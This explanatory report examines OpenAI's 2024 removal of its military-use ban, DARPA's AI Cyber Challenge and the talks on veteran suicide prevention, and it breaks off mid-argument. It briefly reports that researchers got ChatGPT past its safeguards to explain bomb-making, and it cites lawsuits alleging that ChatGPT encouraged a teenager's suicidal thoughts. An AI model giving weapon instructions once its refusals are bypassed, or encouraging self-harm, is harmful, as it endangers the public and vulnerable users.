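# OpenAI's first disclosed defense projects, on cybersecurity and veteran suicide prevention (January 2024)

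## The policy change and what OpenAI disclosed at Davos

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, publishes policies on how customers may use its models. Until 10 January 2024, those policies barred "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI deleted the phrase that day. On 16 January, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, gave two examples of work that the old wording might have blocked. One was a cybersecurity project with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The other was an early exploration of whether OpenAI's technology could help prevent suicide among military veterans.

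### The old wording and the new

*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, by Sam Biddle of The Intercept, revealed the deletion and quoted both versions of the page. The old version banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new one forbids customers to harm themselves or anyone else with the service, and its examples include developing or using weapons. *OpenAI (Partially) Lifts Ban on Military Generative AI Projects*, from the trade site Voicebot, quotes the full new clause, which also lists promoting suicide or self-harm, injuring others, destroying property, and "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system". The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* (2024) has screenshots of the page before and after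 the change.

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use but kept its ban on particular acts, including weapons work, by anyone. A soldier who used ChatGPT to tidy up a procurement form would have broken the old rule, at least on its face, but would not break the new one. The word "unauthorized" also leaves room for security work that a system's owner has agreed to. When The Intercept asked whether the harm clause covered all military use, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say, but answered that any use of the technology, "including by the military", to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property was prohibited.

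The scope of the old ban was less clear than OpenAI and its critics later implied. The policy listed "military and warfare" as an example under the heading of physical harm. This could mean that OpenAI considered all military work dangerous and banned all of it. It could also mean that the ban applied only to military activity with a high risk of physical harm, in which case it would not have covered a tool for repairing software.

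OpenAI had an earlier chance to clarify the scope of its old rule. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), published that May, began with remarks by an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with maps and satellite analysis. The official had talked at a conference about combining the agency's work with "some of that ChatGPT sort of stuff". The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy in such a case. A spokesperson, Alex Beck, sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. Eight months later, OpenAI gave the rule's unclear scope as a reason for changing it.

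In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had updated the policies on 10 January 2024 "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", without mentioning the military. That is a fair account of most of the rewrite. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for the Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks revisions to online terms, Bai (2024) found that OpenAI had re-sorted its prohibitions into three lists and added rules for people who build "GPTs", customized versions of ChatGPT. OODA Loop noted that OpenAI opened its GPT Store, a marketplace for them, on the same day.

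Bai also described the "universal" list as combining the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples. This is true of the weapons restriction but not of the one on "military and warfare", which OpenAI deleted. Bai's mistake suggests that even an attentive reader could easily miss the deletion in such a large reorganization. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it on Friday, 12 January.

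### The DARPA work was already public

The cybersecurity project was five months old by then. On 9 August 2023, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, DARPA (2023) launched the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year prize competition for AI systems that find and fix vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. OpenAI's role was public from the start. *Several leading AI companies*, a White House press release from the same day, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in its headline. DARPA announced in its own release, which Intelligence Community News reproduced, that the four companies "will collaborate with DARPA". They were to lend expertise and let competitors use their models.

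The military ban was still in force. The Intercept had quoted it in May, and OpenAI's changelog shows no revision between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024. So for five months the company openly helped a Pentagon agency while its own policies barred customers from military uses.

There are ways to reconcile the two. The usage policies are rules for customers, and OpenAI may not have thought they limited its own partnerships, although the competitors would be using its models in a contest run by a military agency. Or the company may have read the ban in the narrower way, as never covering defensive software work. In January 2024 its spokespeople made neither argument and said only that it "was not clear" whether the old policies would have allowed such work.

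The DARPA collaboration started before OpenAI lifted the ban, so the ban had not kept the company out of defense work entirely. At most, it made the collaboration awkward to defend and perhaps discouraged other projects that are not publicly known.

### How OpenAI explained the change

The dates on the articles show that OpenAI gave its reasons in stages. In the 12 January report, Felix said the company wanted principles "that are both easy to remember and apply", since ordinary users could now build GPTs. An early copy of that report, credited to Biddle and reposted on Reader Supported News, has nothing about DARPA.

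Among the dated reports, Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* is the first to mention DARPA. On 14 January at 10:22 a.m. US Eastern time, Engadget added a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was "already working with DARPA" to encourage new tools for securing open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Critical infrastructure and industry depend on much of this software. The spokesperson said the policy update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

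*OpenAI (Partially) Lifts Ban on Military Generative AI Projects* carried the same text nearly word for word on 15 January, as did Army Technology, which printed it as a comment to its sister site Verdict. The Intercept updated its article on 16 January with a later email from Felix that made the same points. OpenAI had evidently prepared one statement and sent it to everyone who asked. The statement also ruled out "communications surveillance", which is not among the examples in the harm clause.

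OpenAI could have rewritten the policy both to make it more readable and to allow defense work. But it gave only the first reason when it made the change, and added the second after a reporter noticed that the line about military use was missing. Although this doesn't prove that the company meant to hide anything, it makes the changelog a poor guide to why the line was removed.

The Washington Times (2024) asked OpenAI whether DARPA itself had broken the company's rules. The question concerned a different DARPA program, whose manager, Alvaro Velasquez, had told a defense industry symposium in October 2023 that DARPA-funded researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and "got ChatGPT to tell us how to make a bomb". OpenAI replied with its standard statement about clarity. The Washington Times concluded that the company had rewritten its rules so that its existing Pentagon work could proceed.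 That fits the dates better than accounts that place the work after the rewrite.

### What Makanju said

Brad Stone of Bloomberg interviewed Makanju and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Tuesday, 16 January at Bloomberg House, the news company's venue in Davos. Defense was evidently a small part of the conversation, since the blurb for Bloomberg's recording, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*, mentions the coming presidential election and the wide adoption of AI but not the Pentagon.

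Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) gives the fullest version of her argument for the edit. She said OpenAI had previously had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought would rule out uses that were "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world". She presented the deletion as part of a broader update adjusting the policies to new uses of OpenAI's tools. The bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people remained.

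Makanju herself described the old ban in broad terms, qualified only by "essentially", but she attributed to "many people" the inference that it would rule out uses like these. In the remarks that reporters quoted, she gave no example of a project that OpenAI had refused or halted because of the old wording.

Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military community, quoted Makanju on both projects. "We've been doing work with the Department of Defense on cybersecurity tools", she said, for open-source software that secures critical infrastructure. She also said, "We've been exploring whether it can assist with (prevention of) veteran suicide." The interviewer asked whether the United States had requested that OpenAI restrict its cooperation with foreign militaries. Makanju said no, adding that the company's focus for now was on American security agencies and that "democracies need to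 be in the lead on this technology".

The veteran talks appear to be the only new project Makanju revealed. The DARPA collaboration had been public since August, and OpenAI's spokespeople had been citing it for at least two days, but no earlier company statement in these reports mentions veterans. Bloomberg wrote of "a number of projects" with the Pentagon, so there may have been others, but neither Makanju nor the spokespeople named a third.

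### How the press reported it

The reports differ most on the veteran suicide prevention project, about which Makanju gave the least detail. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI "has had initial talks with the US government" about ways to help prevent veteran suicide. Semafor reported that the company was in discussions with the government about "developing tools" for that purpose. Futurism, drawing on Bloomberg's report, wrote that OpenAI was "looking into ways to prevent veteran suicide".

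Stars and Stripes went further, reporting that OpenAI had "teamed up with the Defense Department" on the problem and calling this one of several ongoing initiatives between the company and the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Creator Pairing With Pentagon on Suicide Prevention and Cybersecurity, Executive Says*, a digest on SoS-VO, a site for security researchers, repeats this stronger claim under a similarly strong headline.

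Makanju's quoted sentence supports much less than that. She named no partner in it, and "exploring whether" does not describe a joint project. Stars and Stripes may have carried the Department of Defense over from her remark about cybersecurity, which it printed immediately before. The difference matters because a separate civilian department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), runs veterans' health care. If the talks were with the VA, they were not military work in the ordinary sense, and it is harder to see why a ban on "military and warfare" would have prevented them. Bloomberg's "initial talks with the US government" is the safest wording, because Bloomberg conducted the interview and the phrase does not specify a department.

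But even Bloomberg's wording became stronger overnight. By the morning of 17 January, Bloomberg Law was running the story as *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects (1)* (2024). The article still described initial talks, but the headline presented them as a project and as a reason for ending the ban.

The errors about cybersecurity are smaller. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was "developing tools" with the Pentagon, but according to the August announcements, the competitors would build the tools and OpenAI would supply models and advice. CNBC, in a report that NBC San Diego republished, linked the policy change to when OpenAI "begins to work" with the Pentagon and omitted the veteran talks. Someone who read only that report would think the policy changed before the work began, when in fact the work came first.

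### What she left out

Makanju did not name a contract, budget or timetable for either project, or any government office responsible for the veteran talks. Stars and Stripes noted that she gave no further details. Announcements from the previous August provided information about the DARPA work, but there was no comparable source for the veteran talks.

*Pentagon to ink CRADA with OpenAI* (Roaten, 2024) reports that two weeks later, on 31 January, Maynard Holliday, assistant secretary of defense for critical technologies, announced that the department was preparing a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with the company, a contract under which a federal body and an outside partner do research together. Holliday expected both sides to sign within a few months but described the agreement as "not anywhere near finalised". He said OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to suggest use cases to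 pilot. He did not disclose what the agreement would contain or link it to AIxCC or veterans.

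## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and OpenAI's part in it

AIxCC, the competition Makanju was referring to in her remark about cybersecurity, ended in August 2025. DARPA has published its rules and results, the teams have released their code, and a group of organizers and competitors has written a long study of it. Together, these sources describe the project and OpenAI's part in it fairly precisely.

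### Why flaws in open-source software matter

Most companies build their software partly from open-source components, which volunteers often maintain. The same component can end up in thousands of products. DARPA, citing the Linux Foundation, said that open-source code is in roughly 80% of modern software stacks, including those that run cars, factories and electrical grids. A flaw in a popular component exposes everyone who uses it, and a few unpaid people may be responsible for fixing it.

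The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a civilian agency, joined the competition in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the tools into use. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that ransomware attacks on US health care grew 300% over a decade. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until someone pays, and such attacks have forced hospitals to send patients elsewhere.

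### One task in the final

Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities on its own. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the competition rules, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven finalists' approaches. When the scored round opened in late June 2025, the teams lost access to their systems, which then ran for about 143 hours with no human help.

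Each task began when the organizers sent every system a copy of a real open-source project in which they had planted flaws. In some tasks, a system had 12 hours to search the whole codebase, as if the project had just put out a new release. In others, it got the codebase plus one recent change and had six hours to find what the change had broken. The code came with harnesses, small programs that pass data into a chosen part of the software.

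The system then searched for flaws in two ways. The older method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until one crashes it. Fuzzing is fast but doesn't take into account what the code is for, so it rarely produces an input that has to meet a strict format, such as a valid PDF. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read the code, pick out suspicious passages and write short scripts that generate inputs aimed at them. Most teams combined the two methods. Even a language model's failed attempt could give the fuzzer a better starting point.

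To earn credit for discovering a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. The organizers then ran the input themselves to see whether the program crashed reliably.

A language model then drafted a patch to the source code. The system typically rebuilt the software, tried the triggering input again and ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the model received the failure output and made another attempt. Once the system submitted a patch, the organizers rebuilt the software and ran functional tests, some of which may not have been available to the system. After the deadline, they also tested the patch against every triggering input for that flaw, including those that rival teams had found, so a patch that only filtered out one bad input would probably fail. The rules also barred shortcuts, such as fixing a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

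In some tasks, the organizers also sent out reports of the kind that automated code checkers produce, and the systems had to judge whether each one was correct. Of the 13 reports, eight were right and five were wrong. A system could also submit a bundle, which linked its proof, its patch and the report as findings about a single flaw.

### How the scoring worked

| Submission | Points | What earned them |
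|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 to 2 | An input that reliably triggers the flaw |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A fix that removes the flaw and keeps the software working |
| Report assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A correct verdict on a bug report |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Correct links between findings; a wrong link costs points |

The first three earned fewer points the later they were submitted. The organizers multiplied the full score by 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so a submission at the last minute earned half the full score.

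Suppose a system immediately proves a flaw, patches it, correctly assesses a report about it and links all three. It earns 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 1 for the assessment. Linking them adds 4 points, which is half the combined value of the proof and the patch, and another 3 for tying the report to both. The total is 16 points. The same work submitted at the deadline would earn 9.5.

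That assumes every submission was accurate. The organizers also multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions. This penalized guessing much more than occasional errors. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its score.

Patches were worth three times as much as proofs because maintainers who receive only a proof still have to fix the problem, and an attacker could use the proof too. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, program manager Andrew Carney said that plenty of people were already working on automated discovery and that the gap was in developing patches. Under this weighting, the team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth out of seven because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches.

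### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI gave the competition technical support and prepaid credits for using its models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams. Microsoft contributed expertise.

The companies had given less for the 2024 semifinal. In a March announcement, DARPA (2025) said the four companies provided each team with $5,000 in credits, which could mean $5,000 from each company or $5,000 altogether. DARPA's August account lists the $5,000 in model credits separately from Microsoft's cloud computing credits, but it is still unclear whether the other three companies gave $5,000 each or $5,000 between them.

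The sources also appear to conflict on model credits for the final. If three companies each gave every team $50,000, a team had $150,000 in credits, but Zhang and colleagues give a total of $50,000 per team, alongside $85,000 for cloud computing. The two figures probably measure different things. DARPA described the donations as support for developing the systems, which took months. The scoring guide set a separate spending limit for each round, and submissions made after a system had overspent did not count. In the first two practice rounds, the limit for models was $10,000, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). The $50,000 was probably the limit for the scored round, since Zhang and colleagues measure each team's spending in that round against it.

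OpenAI built none of the competing systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, had members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second, and Theori, a group of American and South Korean researchers, came third. The government funded the prizes, which DARPA (2024) put at $29.5 million over the two years. OpenAI's credits for the final were worth a little over 1% of that. The rules required competitors to follow the model companies' terms of service, which for OpenAI would include its usage policies.

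OpenAI's January 2024 statements about DARPA fit AIxCC, but they don't rule out other work for the agency in 2023 or 2024.

### The results

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The counts of flaws found and patched didn't change, so the correction raised the success rates, which had been 77% for finding flaws and 61% for patching them. The old total still appears in some sources, such as the September podcast.

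DARPA's text also describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified", but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found, up from 68% (15 of 22) in the semifinal. They improved somewhat at fixing the flaws they found, and much more at finding them.

However, the two rounds tested the systems under different conditions. In the semifinal, each system had four hours and $100 worth of model use per task, and could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself. The final loosened all three limits, and the models were a year newer. The totals also combine every team's results, and no system came close to 54 on its own. Trail of Bits (2025) counted 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches for its runner-up system, Buttercup.

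Besides the planted flaws, the systems found real ones. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25, with 12 patched. According to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from a nonprofit that coordinated the work, security engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues after the final, before anyone reported them to the projects. But some of the 27 were not security problems by the projects' own standards. The maintainers of Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect errors when it processes documents, so a document that causes one does not count as a vulnerability. Projects had already fixed other issues by the time engineers checked them. The competition therefore found fewer than 27 real vulnerabilities, and DARPA's count of 18 may also be too high.

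DARPA's cost figure, about $152 per task, needs similar care. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides from the award ceremony, gives it as the cost per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. One flaw could produce all four. Running Buttercup in the final cost $39,600, or about $2,100 for each of its 19 patches, excluding the cost of building it. That is far more than $152, but still cheap compared with the larger rewards that companies pay for reported bugs.

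### How much of this was the AI?

Zhang and colleagues had access to the full competition database. They also had a stake in the outcome, since some were on competing teams and others worked at Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organize the contest. Their most interesting findings make the contest look easier than DARPA's numbers do, which is a reason to trust them.

An ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organizers had meant the flaws in some of the C tasks to be easy to find, because they wanted those tasks to test patching.

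They then gave the flaws to two simple patching agents, programs in which a language model uses a few tools to work through a repair. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, fixed 33 flaws, and a bare-bones patcher fixed 31, about half in each case. In these laboratory conditions, the fuzzer ran only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and the agents were given the inputs that triggered the flaws. In the contest, a system had to find those inputs itself while handling many other tasks.

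Even so, language models clearly helped. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, and patched 16 that neither agent could fix. Triggering many of the 22 required an input in a complicated format, or one that would survive several rounds of decoding. One team found several of them using only basic fuzzing and inputs generated by language models.

Reliability decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, largely because its system kept running, while the other two systems stopped partway through the week. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs for one flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Theori would have come second without a 16-point penalty for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques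 would have finished in the top three.

The results also can't be credited to any one company's models. The study's figures for the scored round add up to about $79,000 spent on language models, of which roughly $55,000 went to Anthropic, $20,000 to OpenAI, and most of the rest to Google. Cloud computing, much of it for fuzzing, cost another $277,000. Spending is only a rough guide to importance, because prices differ. Carney's slides list each team's three most-used models, and all seven lists include an OpenAI model. Team Atlanta's three were all from OpenAI, but it spent three times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. Trail of Bits spent $600 of its $21,100 on OpenAI's models, while Theori spent $8,200 of its $11,500.

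The systems combined these models with fuzzers and other tools, and the competition's logs are too incomplete to show which component found which flaw. To measure OpenAI's contribution, someone would have to rerun the systems without its models. Every finalist used OpenAI's models, but most of what the two leading teams spent on models went to Anthropic's.

### What became of the systems

Finalists had to release their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes, and all seven did so. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, for using the systems on important real software. By the time that program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

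Outsiders found the systems harder to use. Many depended on the competition's own infrastructure, as Diecks (2026) explains in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. In response, Team Atlanta built OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems elsewhere. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took it on in April 2026. The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain, which grew out of another finalist's system. Woeste credits FuzzingBrain with finding 62 vulnerabilities across 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 more with OSS-CRS. Some of these vulnerabilities may overlap with the 83.

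The systems are being used, but mostly by the people who built them. Neither Woeste nor Diecks names a hospital, utility or other infrastructure operator that runs one.

OpenAI has since moved from supplying credits to running its own cyber-defense programs. It places fewer restrictions on vetted security workers through Trusted Access for Cyber, and in June 2026 it announced Project Daybreak to patch software at scale with partners. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, and wrote patches for them. Each vulnerability could let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

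By late 2026, AI could find serious flaws in bulk, but it was harder to tell whether its patches were correct. In the AIxCC study, human reviewers rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches that had passed every automated check, and 46% of the simpler agent's. The OSS-CRS team later reviewed 630 AI-written patches and, as Diecks reports, found 20 to 40% of them wrong in the same way. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested an OpenAI and an Anthropic model on six real vulnerabilities and found that both seldom produced a complete fix, though they chose difficult cases and newer models have come out since they began in May 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that benchmarks add to the difficulty, because their scores often fail to distinguish a patch that fixes a flaw from one that only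 stops the crash.

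## The talks on preventing veteran suicide

The public record of the veteran talks is little more than a few phrases in press reports, whereas AIxCC left behind rules, code and a detailed study. In Bloomberg's account of the "initial talks", Makanju named no agency, product or result. OpenAI, VA and the Pentagon appear to have published nothing about the talks since. The talks may have ended after a meeting or two, or continued in private.

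### The 2024 hearings on AI at VA

VA officials testified to Congress about AI twice in the month after Makanju's interview. The first hearing, on 29 January, was mostly about privacy. Its transcript, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025), includes an exchange about suicide risk but doesn't mention OpenAI.

The second hearing, on 15 February, came closer to the subject. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, asked what VA was doing with AI to prevent or predict veteran suicide (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Artificial Intelligence at VA*, 2025). Charles Worthington, VA's chief technology officer, named one tool that estimates patients' suicide risk and another that searches customer feedback for comments from veterans who may need help. Carolyn Clancy, a senior VA health official, added that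 VA was working with "external contractors" to use AI with veterans outside its health system.

Clancy didn't name the contractors. OpenAI could have been one of them, but nothing she said suggests that it was, and nobody mentioned the company in the oral testimony. Worthington had limited his answer to tools already in operation, so he would have had no reason to mention exploratory talks.

In November 2025, OpenAI announced a free year of ChatGPT Plus, its paid subscription, for people within 12 months of leaving the military. The company presented the offer, which is not a suicide-prevention program, as help with the move to civilian life, including tasks such as writing a résumé.

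### The scale of the problem

VA's newest annual report counts 6,488 veterans who died by suicide in 2024, or 17.7 a day. That is down from 6,662, or 18.2 a day, in 2023, according to *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows* (Slayton, 2026). But VA originally reported 6,398 deaths for 2023 and added 264 as it received more information. If it adds as many to the 2024 count, the decline will become an increase.

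The suicide rate among veterans is about twice that among other adults. RAND's *Suicide Among Veterans* reports 2022 rates of 34.7 and 17.1 per 100,000, respectively.

VA is mainly responsible for preventing veteran suicides and calls suicide prevention its top clinical priority. The Pentagon deals with suicide among people still serving. It says its annual report on the subject covers service members and, where data are available, their families.

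A tool that works only on VA's patient records would also miss many of the veterans at risk. About 61% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2023 had received no VA health care in the last year of their lives, according to *VA Releases Newest Veteran Suicide Data* (2026). In 2024, the suicide rate fell 4.8% among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose 3.7% among those who were not. The two groups differ in many ways, so these figures don't show that VA care caused the difference.

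### Predicting risk from health records

AI could do at least three different jobs in suicide prevention: predicting who is at risk, training crisis-line staff, and talking with people in distress. It isn't publicly known which of these OpenAI had in mind.

Since 2017, VA has used a program called REACH VET to predict suicide risk. Each month, a statistical model scores patients using their health records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays. The program selects the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility. A coordinator gives their names to their clinicians, who review their treatment and contact them to offer more help. REACH VET doesn't use a large language model, and a company that sells one would not be an obvious supplier for this kind of work.

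Charles Worthington said in his written testimony for the February hearing (*Statement of Charles Worthington*, 2024) that REACH VET had identified more than 117,000 veterans. He said VA's evaluation had linked the program to fewer mental health admissions, emergency visits and suicide attempts, and to more outpatient visits and more new safety plans, which set out what a person will do and whom they will call in a crisis.

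McCarthy and colleagues published that evaluation in JAMA Network Open in 2021. It covered about 173,000 veterans but was not a randomized trial. The researchers measured how patients' outcomes changed after the program selected them, and compared those changes with the changes among patients who scored just below the cutoff and among similar patients from before the program began. Recorded suicide attempts fell by about 5% relative to the comparison groups. This design is much better than a before-and-after comparison, because patients selected at their worst moment often improve anyway, but it can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

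The evidence on deaths is weaker. Clancy told the subcommittee that VA had seen a decrease in deaths from all causes, but said it was hard to tell how much of that involved suicide. Worthington's written list of benefits doesn't include any reduction in deaths.

VA has also tried using software to extract signs of suicide risk from clinicians' notes about their patients. At the January hearing, its chair, Matthew Rosendale, asked how often the software produced false positives and what accuracy VA considered acceptable. Gil Alterovitz, the director of VA's National AI Institute, gave no figure for either but said that a person always looked at the results.

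Rosendale worried that a false alarm could lead to restrictions on a veteran's freedoms, including gun ownership. He also asked whether veterans would be less open with their doctors if they knew that software was searching the notes. Alterovitz agreed that VA had no consistent process for telling them. Patients have no choice about such a tool unless they know it is being used, but telling them could make the notes less informative.

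### Why a good test still produces mostly false alarms

Suicide is rare enough, even among veterans, that even an accurate test will mostly flag people who will not die by suicide. Suppose VA screens one million people, of whom 350 (35 per 100,000) will die by suicide within a year. The test has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of those who will die by suicide, and 95% specificity, meaning it clears 95% of those who won't.

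| | Will die by suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 49,980 | 50,260 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 949,670 | 949,740 |
| Total | 350 | 999,650 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags about 50,260 people, including 280 of the 350 who will die by suicide that year. That is only about 1 in 180 of those flagged, but the list is still useful because their risk is about 16 times the population average of about 1 in 2,860.

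Raising the specificity to 99% would shorten the list to about 10,280 people, of whom about 1 in 37 would die by suicide. VA has more than 9 million patients, so the original test would flag about 450,000 of them.

REACH VET keeps its list manageable by setting a very high cutoff. In a population of a million, the top 0.1% is 1,000 people. If their risk were 40 times the average, they would account for about 14 of the year's 350 suicides, and the other 336 would be among people the program hadn't selected. Lowering the cutoff would identify more of those people but create more false alarms, a trade-off that better software can reduce but not remove.

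A clinician can't tell from a score which of the 180 people is in danger, and treating all of them as if they were about to die would harm many and overwhelm the staff. Someone therefore has to talk to each person, find out what is happening in their life and decide with them what help to offer. The score can help prevent suicides only if staff have time to make those calls.

Miller-Meeks cited a medical alert that performed badly in practice. The tool, designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Sepsis is much more common in hospitals than suicide is among veterans, and doctors can confirm it within days.

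### Training crisis-line staff

VA runs the Veterans Crisis Line, which answers calls, texts and online chats at all hours. *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the line handled about 3.8 million contacts in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Annual contacts rose by nearly 40% over that period. By March 2025, the line employed more than 1,000 responders.

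New responders get classroom lessons and then take live calls while experienced colleagues observe, so some of their practice is with real callers, who may be in danger. Trainees can make mistakes with simulated callers without hurting anyone.

ReflexAI, a company that was among the winners of VA's 2022 suicide-prevention competition, Mission Daybreak, offers such a simulation. The tool uses language models to play a person in crisis so that responders can practice the conversation. Worthington described it to Congress as a way to build and practice skills, but he gave no figures on how many responders had used it or whether they handled real calls better afterwards.

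OpenAI's technology is well suited to this job. A language model can play many different callers, and a trainee can repeat a difficult conversation as often as needed. If the model says something unrealistic or inappropriate, a trainer can correct it later. The main danger is that staff learn habits that work with the simulation but not with real callers.

GAO's findings suggest a need for training. The crisis line has a special unit for callers with complex needs, including people who call very often or threaten staff. These callers were increasingly reaching responders who might not have had the unit's 32-hour training.

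### Talking with people in distress

A chatbot that talks directly to veterans would be a much riskier use of the same technology, but it could be available at any hour and might reach people who avoid VA. The crisis line's text and chat service was also under strain. Responders sometimes handled more than one conversation at a time, which raised the average wait for a first reply to a text from under 30 seconds to about a minute and made people more likely to give up.

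But besides replying, a crisis responder assesses the person's risk, deals with the immediate crisis and asks a supervisor for guidance when necessary, according to GAO. If someone is in imminent danger, crisis-line staff can send emergency services. They can also alert a suicide prevention coordinator at a VA medical center to arrange further care. A chatbot could do part of this work only if people were available to do the rest.

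VA's own general-purpose AI chat tools are for its staff, but errors in the tools clinicians use can still affect patients' treatment. In January 2026, VA's inspector general warned that the health system had no formal process for identifying, tracking and resolving the risks these tools posed to patients. A suicide-prevention chatbot would need at least as much oversight, though the warning wasn't about one.

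Many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week, though OpenAI didn't say how many were veterans.

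OpenAI also reported that its updated model had responded as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI set the standard and chose hard cases, so the other 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. But with so many users, even a low failure rate would affect many people. The company had acknowledged that August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a lonely or desperate person might have.

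By then, families had begun suing OpenAI. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. In November, plaintiffs filed seven more California suits against the company, four of them over deaths by suicide.

In its response to the Raines, OpenAI denied causing their son's death. It argued that he had violated its terms by misusing ChatGPT, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is correct, a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still say harmful things in between.

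## Were these benign, non-weapons uses?

Neither project involved building a weapon. AIxCC produced software that repairs other software, and suicide prevention is far removed from combat. The projects are easier to defend than the larger claim OpenAI used them to support, that it could remove its ban on military use without weakening its protection against harm.

### The argument for dropping the ban

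OpenAI never set out its argument in full, but the statements it made in January 2024 amount to this:

1. A blanket ban on military use might rule out work that does good.
2. Securing open-source software and preventing veteran suicide are examples of such work.
3. A rule against causing harm and making weapons is clearer than a ban on military use.
4. OpenAI can therefore drop the ban and keep the protection.

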